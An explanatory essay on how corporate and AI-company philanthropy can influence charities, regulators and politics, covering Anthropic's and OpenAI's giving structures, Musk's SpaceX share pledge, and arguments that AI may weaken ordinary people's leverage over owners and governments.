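In Alaska and Norway, voters can remove the politicians who decide how to spend the oil money. Private donors decide for themselves how to spend their money, and their gifts can change politics without bribery. A charity that relies on a company's money may stop criticising the company, and may also repeat its views, which sound more disinterested coming from a charity. Public officials with tight budgets may take up whatever donors will pay for, even if voters would have chosen something else.

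These effects are hard to measure. A charity that drops a campaign rarely explains why. Donors also tend to pick charities that already agree with them, so a charity's agreement with its donor doesn't prove that the gift caused it.

### Charities that went quiet

Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several parts of the United States until 2010, when it suddenly stopped. It had received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the year before. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes this case and others like it. The coal company Peabody often gave money to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, until the branch criticised fossil fuels in comments to the federal Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch president asked about a missing grant, the company replied that it gave money only "to our friends".

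Other recipients repeated their donors' arguments. The NAACP's Florida conference received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, as the donations doubled, the conference sent state regulators comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. The regulators cited those comments when they cut the state's energy-saving goals by 90%. The organisation's director later said it was clear they had to support the utilities if they wanted the money.

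Such cases prove that gifts can buy silence or support, but they do not show how often this happens, because journalists and researchers notice the most striking ones. Recipients can also object. In 2019 the NAACP's national office published a paper warning its branches about energy companies' donations. The president and six board members of GLAAD, a gay rights group, resigned after news broke that it had endorsed a merger by its donor AT&T. Both organisations had reputations to protect, but the public had to find out about the money first.

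### Charitable gifts that follow committee seats

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) studied 324 foundations attached to large US companies between 1998 and 2014 to find out how common political motives are in their giving. A member of the House of Representatives can start to matter to a company when the member changes committees or the company changes the issues on which it lobbies. For example, a member can become important to a bank by joining the Financial Services Committee. If the bank's foundation gives for purely charitable reasons, the new seat should not affect how much it gives to food banks in that member's district.

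When the number of a company's lobbying issues covered by a member of Congress's committees rose by 1%, the company's campaign contributions to the member rose by about 0.64%, and its foundation's gifts to charities in the member's district rose by about 0.04%. These estimates compare each foundation's giving to each district over time, so a company's lasting attachment to its home town cannot explain the result. Both kinds of giving also fell when a member left Congress and recovered as the successor gained seniority.

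Foundations also favoured charities with a member of Congress on the board. In 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to the Joe Baca Foundation, a charity in Congressman Joe Baca's California district. Baca sat on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees. This small grant proves nothing by itself, but across the whole sample a foundation was more likely to give to such a charity when the member's committees dealt with the company's issues.

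The economists then assumed that campaign contributions are entirely political. Charitable gifts responded about one-sixteenth as strongly, which implies that 6.3% of corporate giving was political. That would have been about $1.13 billion in 2014, two and a half times what companies' political action committees gave to candidates. US corporate giving has since passed $40 billion a year, according to *Targeted Corporate Philanthropy* (Vansteenkiste, 2026), so the same share would now be about $2.5 billion.

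The 6.3% figure depends on the assumption that a committee seat raises the value of campaign money and charity to the company by the same proportion. If the seat raises the value of campaign money twice as much as the value of charity, the political share doubles to 12.6%. Even then, most corporate giving would have no political motive. The study also did not measure what companies got in return, and a member can take credit for a local youth centre without changing a vote.

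### What charities told regulators

*Hall of Mirrors* comes closer to measuring influence. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite public comments and respond to them in the final version. A court can overturn a rule if the agency ignores the comments. An agency might reasonably discount a bank's complaint about a banking rule but take it more seriously if a housing charity agrees. Bertrand and colleagues matched the tax records of corporate foundations to the comments that companies and charities filed between 2003 and 2016.

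In a given year, a particular company and charity had about a one in 570 chance of commenting on the same rule. A gift in that year or the year before raised the chance by 76%, or by 46% in the strictest version of the analysis. In that version, gifts made just after the comments had no such link. The 76% increase means that each year about one more in every 750 pairs with a recent gift commented on the same rule. But large companies support many charities, so on about a tenth of the rules that an average company commented on, a charity it had recently supported commented too.

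The charity's comments also resembled the company's more closely after a gift, by 3% to 6% of a standard deviation. That is enough to move an average pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. Agencies' explanations of their final rules were closer to a company's comments, by 11% to 16% of a standard deviation, when a charity it had recently funded had also commented. Agencies that usually name commenters mentioned such companies 33% more often. Controlling for what companies spent lobbying the agency made no difference.

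The economists suggest that charities may change their comments in return for money, or that companies may find charities that already agree with them and pay them enough to speak up. After a gift, the charity's and the company's comments are worded more alike, even compared with the same pair's other comments, which favours the first interpretation. But the economists also measured how negative the comments were about each rule, to check that charities weren't using a donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor. Gifts had no clear relationship with tone, so this measure gives no evidence that charities moved closer to their donors' opinions.

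Regulators can be misled on either interpretation. If a company funds only the charities that agree with it, regulators hear from those charities more than they otherwise would, and take their support as independent because they don't know about the money. Disclosure would help with this, but it would help less when a charity stays silent, because there is no comment whose funding regulators could check.

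The study is much weaker evidence that gifts silence charities. It included only charities that commented at least once, and it found more comments after gifts. The most active commenter was the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that commented on 816 rules, so corporate grants evidently don't quiet every charity.

### The teachers' union and the AI companies

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a US union with about 1.8 million members, announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in using AI. AFT lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the union's New York City branch as the academy's partners. OpenAI is contributing $10 million over five years, including $2 million in technical support, computing and other in-kind help. The academy aims to reach 400,000 teachers, about a tenth of US teachers. According to Education Week (2026), teachers run the training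 with limited support from the companies.

The academy's budget is about $2.50 a year per union member, a small fraction of members' dues. The union could therefore lose the money without much trouble, unlike a small charity with one main donor.

In September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) acted more like a critic than a dependant. After months of negotiation, the union and Microsoft announced a safety and privacy standard for schools, which AFT (2026) describes as legally enforceable. A week later, according to AFT (2026), the union's president, Randi Weingarten, asked the Treasury secretary to investigate the risks that the AI industry's borrowing poses to members' pensions. Then, in AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she urged officials to give safety as much weight as innovation.

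World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacks the AFT for signing the standard with a company that funds its academy. That funding is grounds for suspicion but not evidence that the money changed the standard's terms. A narrower worry is that the money encourages the union to bargain over how schools use AI instead of whether they should. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI, AFT and Microsoft Reach* (2026) reports that Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, praised the unions but condemned Congress for leaving the job to them.

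Education Week reports that the share of teachers using AI tools nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the academy opened too late to explain much of that. A union that wanted to keep AI out of classrooms would have had to oppose many of its own members. Comparing the union with similar ones that took no company money would test influence better than reading its statements.

A standard that schools or the union can enforce is also worth more than the academy if the companies lose interest, because they can let the academy's funding lapse after five years. The gift did not replace bargaining in this case.

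### Universities, nonprofits and policy groups

In March 2025 OpenAI committed $50 million in grants, computing and software access to a consortium of 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. Evidence from medicine is a reason to be careful with such money. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that industry-sponsored ones reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. A drug company that sponsors a trial of its own product has a more direct interest in the result than an AI company that pays for a historian's computing. The comparison is closer when an AI company funds research that tests its own models or estimates how many jobs they will destroy.

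*Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that Anthropic will give $200 million towards an economic framework for workers displaced by AI, starting with research. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, told Gamboa that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" and that governments should do their own research. In the 1910s, Frank Walsh's investigators made a similar complaint about the Rockefeller Foundation's study of labour relations. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, replied to the criticism of her company that nobody can understand the disruption without studying it. Both can be right, and private research is less of a problem if public agencies also fund their own and researchers can publish results that embarrass the company.

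Anthropic also announced Claude Corps, a $150 million programme that will place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits for a year to help them use AI. At least 400 host organisations will each get a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude. Grants to 400 hosts come to $4 million, less than 3% of the total, so hosts will receive most of the value as staff trained in Anthropic's product. A charity that reorganises its work around Claude may find it hard to switch when the free use ends.

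Anthropic will evaluate the programme after its first year and decide whether to continue. The hosts will know that their funding depends on that decision, much as the St. Louis NAACP did with Peabody. There is no sign so far that Anthropic would punish a critical host. Jennifer Blatz, whose nonprofit StriveTogether will take two fellows, publicly expressed a mild reservation, saying that AI is "not the whole strategy".

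In September and October 2025, OpenAI took applications from nonprofits for a $50 million fund while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still reviewing its plan to restructure. A group hoping for a grant had some reason not to criticise the plan. Dozens of California nonprofits nevertheless urged their attorney general to take a hard line. OpenAI awarded $40.5 million to 208 organisations that December, after both attorneys general had agreed to the restructuring. Any influence would have come from the hope of a grant, which can't be measured from grant records because they omit the groups that applied and got nothing.

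Crary (2026) argues in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* that rich technologists have bought credibility for longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future. In her view, it makes the race to build powerful AI look like philanthropy and present harms look minor. One of her examples is the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped set up. She reports that it received $14 million from Elon Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

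However, in 2023 the same institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which was unlikely to help the companies building them. Crary's stronger point is that money for research on future catastrophe may leave less attention for privacy, biased algorithms and working conditions. She doesn't measure that effect, and donors probably found people who already worried about catastrophe instead of changing anyone's mind. But a public that hears mainly from well-funded experts may still get a lopsided picture, as regulators can when companies pay only the charities that agree with them.

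### Reich and Berger on philanthropic power

On 9 July 2026 the magazine Asterisk brought together two people who have argued about such money for about 15 years. Rob Reich, the political theorist who wrote *Just Giving*, thinks large philanthropy is a form of power. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of global health, AI safety and other causes. *What should we do about all this AI money?* discloses that Asterisk receives money from Coefficient Giving. The magazine still printed Reich's criticisms, along with his advice that AI donors should consider giving through Coefficient Giving.

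Reich defines big philanthropy as directing private assets towards public influence. He argues that power deserves scrutiny in a democracy, and that donors' generosity doesn't exempt them. He described how Bill Gates watched a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising, then decided to try the curriculum in American schools. Reich has ideas about schools too, but he can't pay to test them on other people's children.

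Reich doesn't want to abolish large donations. *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary* (McKey, 2025) summarises two reasons he gives for keeping foundations. They can pay for things that the state neglects, such as avant-garde art or treatments for rare diseases, and they can take risks on problems that last longer than an electoral term. Reich said that donors should then have their successful experiments "audition" for public approval, usually by persuading a legislature to expand them.

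Berger came to philanthropy by asking what he owed to other people, and he sees a billionaire's giving as largely the same kind of act as a gift of a few hundred dollars. Both donors are trying to realise their idea of a good world, and he thinks that requiring them to justify this to the public leaves too little room for personal freedom. Reich accepts this as a description of why people give, but argues that it doesn't entitle them to tax subsidies, legal protection and institutions that can last forever.

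The evidence on recipients supports Reich's view that size matters. Someone who gives $50 a year to the NAACP in St. Louis cannot make it hesitate to criticise coal, but Peabody could. Berger is right that the difference is often one of degree, and Taylor's competitive model could also protect charities if they could choose among many donors with different interests. Berger estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected to Anthropic together hold perhaps $400 billion. If so, critics of AI may find that many of the new donors owe their fortunes to it.

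Berger's best argument concerns people whom voters neglect. His organisation funds research on diseases such as malaria, whose victims mostly don't vote in American elections and are too poor to interest drug companies. Nobody loses a political voice when a donor pays for a malaria vaccine. Elected governments don't reliably treat these people better. Berger notes that the United States cut foreign aid by roughly $40 billion a year in 2025, and the people who lost it had no say. Reich concedes that his theory is hard to apply internationally, because there is no global state. He regards humanitarian giving as a worthy second best, because lasting solutions need a working government in the recipient country.

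The argument is weaker when Berger applies it to American housing. Coefficient Giving has been the largest funder of campaigns to build more homes, and Berger says the people who would benefit most have not yet moved in, so they cannot vote in city elections. But existing residents can vote, and Coefficient Giving is funding one side of their debate. A property developer who wanted looser planning rules could also claim to speak for future residents, just as electric utilities have recruited charities to speak for poor customers. Berger may well be right about housing, but his reasoning would also justify a great deal of lobbying unless it required that voters know who is paying and can refuse.

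Reich's audition also has a weakness, because donors can pay some of the judges. If a foundation funds an experiment in schools, as well as the researchers who evaluate it and the charities that testify for it, legislators may mistake the donor's opinion for independent support. *Hall of Mirrors* suggests that this is plausible. Auditions also favour causes that can win a majority. Groups defending an unpopular minority or a persecuted newspaper need money before they have public approval, and may never get it. A government that can judge which gifts are legitimate could also use that power against its critics. Reich asks for giving to be scrutinised, not licensed, and public disclosure of large grants would meet much of his concern without letting officials choose the recipients.

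### Paternalism

A donor can satisfy both men and still treat the recipients as people who don't know what is good for them. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that philanthropy can be paternalistic when donors put their own judgement in place of other people's about matters that those people should decide. She objects to the unequal relationship, so her criticism can apply even when the gift does some good and nobody has to accept it.

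Carnegie's preference for libraries over higher wages is the obvious example. He credited rich men like himself with "superior wisdom", reasoning that McKey calls "cringe-worthy". Claude Corps is much less extreme, since nonprofits choose to apply and use the help in their own work. But it mostly offers Anthropic's software and people who know how to use it, and a charity that would rather hire a nurse cannot exchange its fellow for one. This design rests on the assumption that AI is what nonprofits need most.

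Paternalism is a poor objection to some gifts in kind. Bed nets can protect neighbours from malaria as well as the people sleeping under them, so a donor has reason to prefer nets to cash without thinking poor families foolish. Vaccine research is an even clearer case, because no family could buy it with its share of the money.

Giving cash is the simplest way to avoid paternalism when people could buy what they need themselves. Reich suggested that donors who don't know what to do should consider GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor households. The households decide how to spend it, but the donors still decide how much to give and when to stop.

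## What AI owners have promised and who can enforce it

Most of the people who have promised money from AI can stop giving whenever they like. By early December 2026, Anthropic, its founders and staff, OpenAI and Elon Musk had promised or set aside shares worth around $500 billion. Very little of that had reached anyone outside the companies, so how easily each donor could back out matters most for now.

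### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

The fund that Anthropic announced in October holds 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). They were worth about $70 billion at $83, the price in Anthropic's November public offering. By 4 December the price had risen about 45%, to roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). At that price, the fund was worth about $102 billion.

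The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so it could switch between different kinds of giving. The choice also leaves the fund outside most of the rules Congress wrote for private foundations in 1969. A foundation with $102 billion would normally have to pay out about $5 billion a year and list its grants in a public tax return. Anthropic's fund has no minimum payout. The company has not said when it will start giving, though it has promised more detail on how it will govern the fund.

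Until then, the shares belong to a company that Anthropic owns. Anthropic is in much the same position as the mine owner would be if he were thinking of giving his town a clinic and opened a bank account labelled "clinic". Residents would have a good idea of his intentions, but he would still have the money.

Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, but it doesn't have to. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 offer price. That would put the first step at $124.50, only about 3% above the early December price, so the board may soon have to decide whether to add a stake now worth about $40 billion.

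Anthropic has also said it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The restriction applies only to the fund, and the company itself has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### Employees' gifts and donor-advised funds

About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme in which the company adds to the shares they pledge to charity. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Canelakes reports TechCrunch's estimate that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and the company would add about $53 billion. At the early December price, those sums would be about $29 billion and $67 billion.

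This is probably the firmest of Anthropic's promises, because the company has filed a written plan that employees can cite if it refuses to pay. The employees also decide how much to give and where it goes. Because thousands of people make these decisions, the arrangement is a little closer to Taylor's competitive model of charity, although they all made their money at the same company.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds and that Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy. An employee who gives her shares to a charity that runs these funds takes her tax deduction at once. She then recommends grants, and the charity nearly always agrees.

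A donor cannot take back money given to a donor-advised fund, so the gift commits her much more firmly than a pledge. The lack of a minimum payout is a weakness, but the industry replies that the money is usually paid out fairly quickly. The National Philanthropic Trust, which runs such accounts, calculated that they paid out about 24% of their assets in 2023, far more than foundations must spend. That figure is an average, however, so many accounts could still have paid out nothing.

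Donor-advised funds also make it harder to trace money. The sponsoring charity publishes its grants but does not have to say whose account each one came from. If an AI company employee's account supported a charity that then commented on a draft AI rule, regulators might have no way to discover the link. Bertrand and colleagues found the same problem with corporate foundations, though researchers could look up those foundations' gifts.

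Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Anthropic has meanwhile pledged $50 million in cash for Bay Area nonprofits through a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a toy programme run by firefighters.

### The cofounders' 80% pledge

Anthropic's seven cofounders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price and about $163 billion in early December. *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (ABC News, 2026) reports the company's statement that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. About two-fifths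 of that 20% depends on the cofounders honoring their pledges.

Anthropic calls its cofounders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in the registration statement it filed before selling shares. The description is accurate, though company lawyers also have good reason to write this way because investors can sue over misleading statements. American courts sometimes enforce a signed pledge to a particular charity, especially if the charity has spent money in reliance on it. The cofounders have named no charity, so nobody can sue to enforce their pledges. A Roman benefactor who promised his city a building in return for an honour had less freedom to back out.

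The cofounders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. That delays the gifts, but it wouldn't stop them from signing a binding agreement now. A better argument for waiting is that they don't yet know where $163 billion would do the most good, and a hasty commitment could tie later decisions to a bad choice, as Attalos Adrastos tried to do at Aphrodisias.

Even if all seven Anthropic cofounders keep the pledge in full, they will not lose control of the company. A company they own together holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Sataua reports that a cofounder can stay in that group while keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares they held when Anthropic went public. Like the Ford family, the cofounders can keep nearly all of their power over the company after giving away most of the wealth they got from it.

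### How earlier billionaires kept their promises

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give away more than half of their wealth in their lifetimes or in their wills. Like the Anthropic pledge, it has no legal force.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies examined the pledge's first American signers. Laura and John Arnold were the only living signers who had already given away more than half their wealth. Of the 22 who had died, eight had kept the pledge. The 32 who were still billionaires had grown much richer, even after inflation. About four-fifths of the money the original group had given went to private foundations, which can hold it for decades.

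The institute favours higher taxes on the rich, and its figures can make signers look worse than they should, because those who intend to give through their wills have not broken a promise yet. But the figures fit the impression of the historian Benjamin Soskis, who told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic's founders promised a percentage of their shares, so the amount pledged at least grows with their fortunes.

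Some signers have given a great deal. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna fund Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. They also invested early in Anthropic, and last year they moved that stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it. Sam Bankman-Fried signed in 2022, but his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. The staff of his grant-making fund resigned, and charities lost grants they were counting on. A donor who intends to pay can still run out of money, and a promise of shares in a single AI company carries some of that risk.

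### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's directors, so the cofounders' votes do not give them the whole board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. When it introduced the trust in 2023, Anthropic explained that directors have a legal incentive to put stockholders first, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic intended the trust to counter that incentive.

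*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how Anthropic's seven board seats are filled. The trust alone elects three directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the cofounders hold most of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but a committee that the cofounders will probably control must approve the choice. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees cannot direct everyday decisions. If they disagree with the company, they have to remove directors, and they may not be able to remove a majority.

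The trustees also answer mainly to one another. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A month before the company's IPO, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the agreement governing the trust was not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the cofounders and employees together can overrule the trust.

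It is still a real check on the cofounders, with more power than Carnegie or Rockefeller ever gave to anyone outside their circle. Since the board will decide how much to add to the Public Benefit Fund, the trustees also indirectly influence that amount. But the people whom AI affects have no say in who the trustees are.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose. Only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, and to do so in a listed company, Delaware law requires them to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A translator who lost her job to Claude therefore could not sue unless she owned about 17,000 shares.

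### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a company under its control to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had the power to object because the nonprofit's assets were charitable. After months of talks with them and public criticism from California charities, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025.

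The two offices approved a revised version that October, on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model. The company has to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

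These are the strongest outside controls on any AI fortune. They meet Bovens's definition fairly well, since a public official can demand an explanation, judge the answer and go to court. Both attorneys general are elected, but only by the voters of two American states, who are a small part of the public that OpenAI affects.

The foundation's independence from the company is less certain. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Delaware required that within a year the foundation have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. That is an improvement, but the other directors could still outvote those two.

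OpenAI's foundation owns about 26% of the company. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the stake at about $130 billion, consistent with the company's $500 billion valuation at the time of the restructuring. The foundation also holds a warrant entitling it to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Anthropic's board can decline to add shares to its fund at a much lower threshold, whereas OpenAI's foundation has a legal claim, though it may never pay out.

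The foundation has said it will spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, but it has set no deadline. Its recent $1 billion in grants is 4% of that sum and less than 1% of its stake. If the 5% rule for private foundations applied, it would have to pay out about $6.5 billion a year. OpenAI can fairly answer that shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell and that a new foundation needs time to find good projects. As with the Rockefeller Foundation, the purpose is so broad that the attorneys general would struggle to enforce a timetable.

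### Musk's shares for American children

On 19 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk promised every child in America a share in SpaceX, which makes the Grok AI models as well as rockets. He called it the "first of many". The gift would have been worth about $10.8 billion, or 1% of his SpaceX holdings (Goswami, 2026, *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*). On 25 November he doubled it to two shares per child, one from himself and one from the company. For 72 million children, that comes to $18.35 billion, or about $255 per child (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*).

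The company's own terms are narrower. SpaceX (2026) committed to giving one new share for every "currently active" Trump Account, a tax-favoured savings account that the government created for children. Musk will match SpaceX's gift share for share. A child without an account would get nothing, and if only a third of children had one, the gift would be worth about $6 billion. SpaceX will create new shares for its half, which slightly reduces the value of existing shares, and Musk cannot transfer his half until June 2027, according to Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, has separately promised more than 2 million of her own shares.

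Once the shares are in a child's account, neither Musk nor SpaceX can take them back, and the child can generally use the money from the year she turns 18. Every account gets the same number of shares, unlike the cash that some Roman donors handed out by rank, so praising or criticising Musk doesn't change what a family receives. But no law obliges Musk to repeat the gift, and nobody could easily make him deliver the first one.

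The gift also does not change who controls SpaceX. Musk would own about fifty times as many shares as all the children combined, so they could not outvote him even if every share carried an equal vote and every child voted together.

Shares could still affect politics by making parents whose children own them a little less willing to support laws that hurt the company, though at $255 a child the effect is probably tiny. Rockefeller's critics had the same worry about charities funded by Standard Oil dividends. It applies more strongly to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund, each of which has nearly all its wealth in one company.

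### Why the owners say they are giving

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Sataua quotes his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Amodei argued that rich people have a duty to help and offered the cofounders' pledge as an example, but wrote that a problem of this size would also need government action, including progressive taxation. He warned other billionaires that opposing a well-designed tax would leave them with a badly designed one.

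In a Fortune (2026) interview about Claude Corps, his sister Daniela Amodei said that philanthropy is part of how the cofounders think a company should run, and that she hopes others will copy some of the company's programmes. SpaceX says that the next generation of Americans should own part of the company that is building their future. OpenAI, which has its own foundation, has also proposed a public wealth fund.

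Others, including Rao, see an attempt to calm a hostile public. The announcement came eight days before Anthropic published its registration statement. That timing fits their view, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation, that a company must settle who owns what before it sells shares to investors. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly.

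The donors' priorities have also drawn criticism. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked Anthropic's cofounders for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. He circulated a 2010 blog post in which Amodei compared how bad it is for an adult to die and for an infant to die. People can reasonably defend or object to such calculations, but voters who object have no say in how the cofounders spend the money.

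The table sets out who controls each promise and whether any voting power goes with the money.

| Promise | Who sets the amount? | Who chooses the use? | Who can withdraw it? | Who can enforce it? | Votes that go with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | The board, with stockholders' approval for the first 5% | Anthropic | Anthropic, for anything the fund has not yet given away | Stockholders at most | None while Anthropic owns the fund |
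| Anthropic's employee match | Employees, at the plan's matching rates | Employees, usually by advising a fund | Nobody, once the shares are donated | Employees, under the written plan | None until someone outside the company buys the shares |
| Anthropic cofounders' pledge | Each cofounder | Each cofounder | Each cofounder | Nobody | The cofounders keep 50.1% of general votes |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | OpenAI, in the 2025 restructuring | The foundation's directors | Nobody, without facing the attorneys general | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The power to appoint and remove the company's directors |
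| SpaceX's share for each account | SpaceX | The child, from about 18 | SpaceX, until it delivers the shares | Probably nobody | Too few to affect a decision |
| Musk's matching share | Musk | The child, from about 18 | Musk, until he delivers the shares | Probably nobody | Too few to affect a decision |

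## Which checks remain if AI owners need fewer people

AI owners can back out of most of their promised gifts, so anyone who wants a say over their wealth, or over what their companies do, needs another way to put pressure on them. Some of the ways people did this in earlier centuries worked only because the powerful needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and AI may reduce that need.

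### What each check depended on

Suppose the mine owner in the earlier example buys machines that dig the coal and drones that guard the gates. Strikes no longer hurt him because he has permanently replaced his miners. Strikers at Homestead and Pullman lost partly because the companies could replace them. People leaving doesn't hurt him either. United Fruit paid for good schools and clinics to keep its workers from leaving, but an owner who needs no workers doesn't have that reason to provide them.

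Tax bargaining, which gave the English parliament power over kings, weakens in a similar way. If the town council gets all its revenue from the automated mine, it has to keep the owner happy and can ignore residents who pay no tax.

Riots also depend on rulers needing people, though less obviously. The crowd that set out to burn down Dio's house in Prusa had no economic hold over him. But a ruler who wants to stop a crowd usually needs soldiers willing to shoot at it, and soldiers sometimes refuse. In Iran in February 1979, the shah's conscripts were deserting and his generals declared the army neutral. A ruler who could use drones in place of soldiers would not face that risk.

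Other checks never depended on a large workforce. Dio's enemies could demand his accounts because they were rich and prominent themselves. Withholding honours works only on a rich man who wants his neighbours' praise.

Courts and secret ballots can also work when people's labour is not needed. The Illinois judges who made the Pullman company give up its town did not need a strike to support them, and an unemployed miner's vote counts as much as the mine manager's. But someone has to carry out judgments, and a government that loses an election has to leave, so both checks need officials and soldiers who will obey the law against a ruler's wishes. In 1992, Algeria's army was able to cancel an election.

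### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening revolt. Governments build schools largely because educated people produce more that can be taxed. Once AI does the work more cheaply, schooling brings no return. Governments could then live on taxes from a few AI companies, much as oil states live on oil, and would have little reason to spend money on anyone else. Drago and Laine also think that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that did not.

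They expect this to be worse than the oil version, because AI keeps improving, does not run out, and can replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. Their proposed warning sign is a change in where governments get their money. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Norway gets about 30% from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%.

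Some oil states have treated their people much better than others, however. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine accept that such threats have worked, but doubt they would work on a ruler whose AI could spot a plot early and whose drones could defeat an uprising. They add that a ruler who has bought peace can always return to repression.

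The argument depends most on the assumption that people lose their influence over who holds power once they stop bringing in money. That is plausible in an autocracy, but pensioners in democracies are a counterexample. Most have stopped working and cost the state more than they pay in tax, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to grow old themselves.

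Drago and Laine do not think the curse is inevitable for democracies. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine also concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, so incentives alone do not determine what happens. But they expect institutions to gradually weaken if nothing else changes, so they also want decentralised technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

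### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. AI would end that need, and people would then find the systems harder to steer. Losing influence over one system can also weaken people's influence over another. For example, a company that replaces its workers has more money to lobby the government that might have slowed it down. This could all happen without anyone planning it, and while most people were getting richer.

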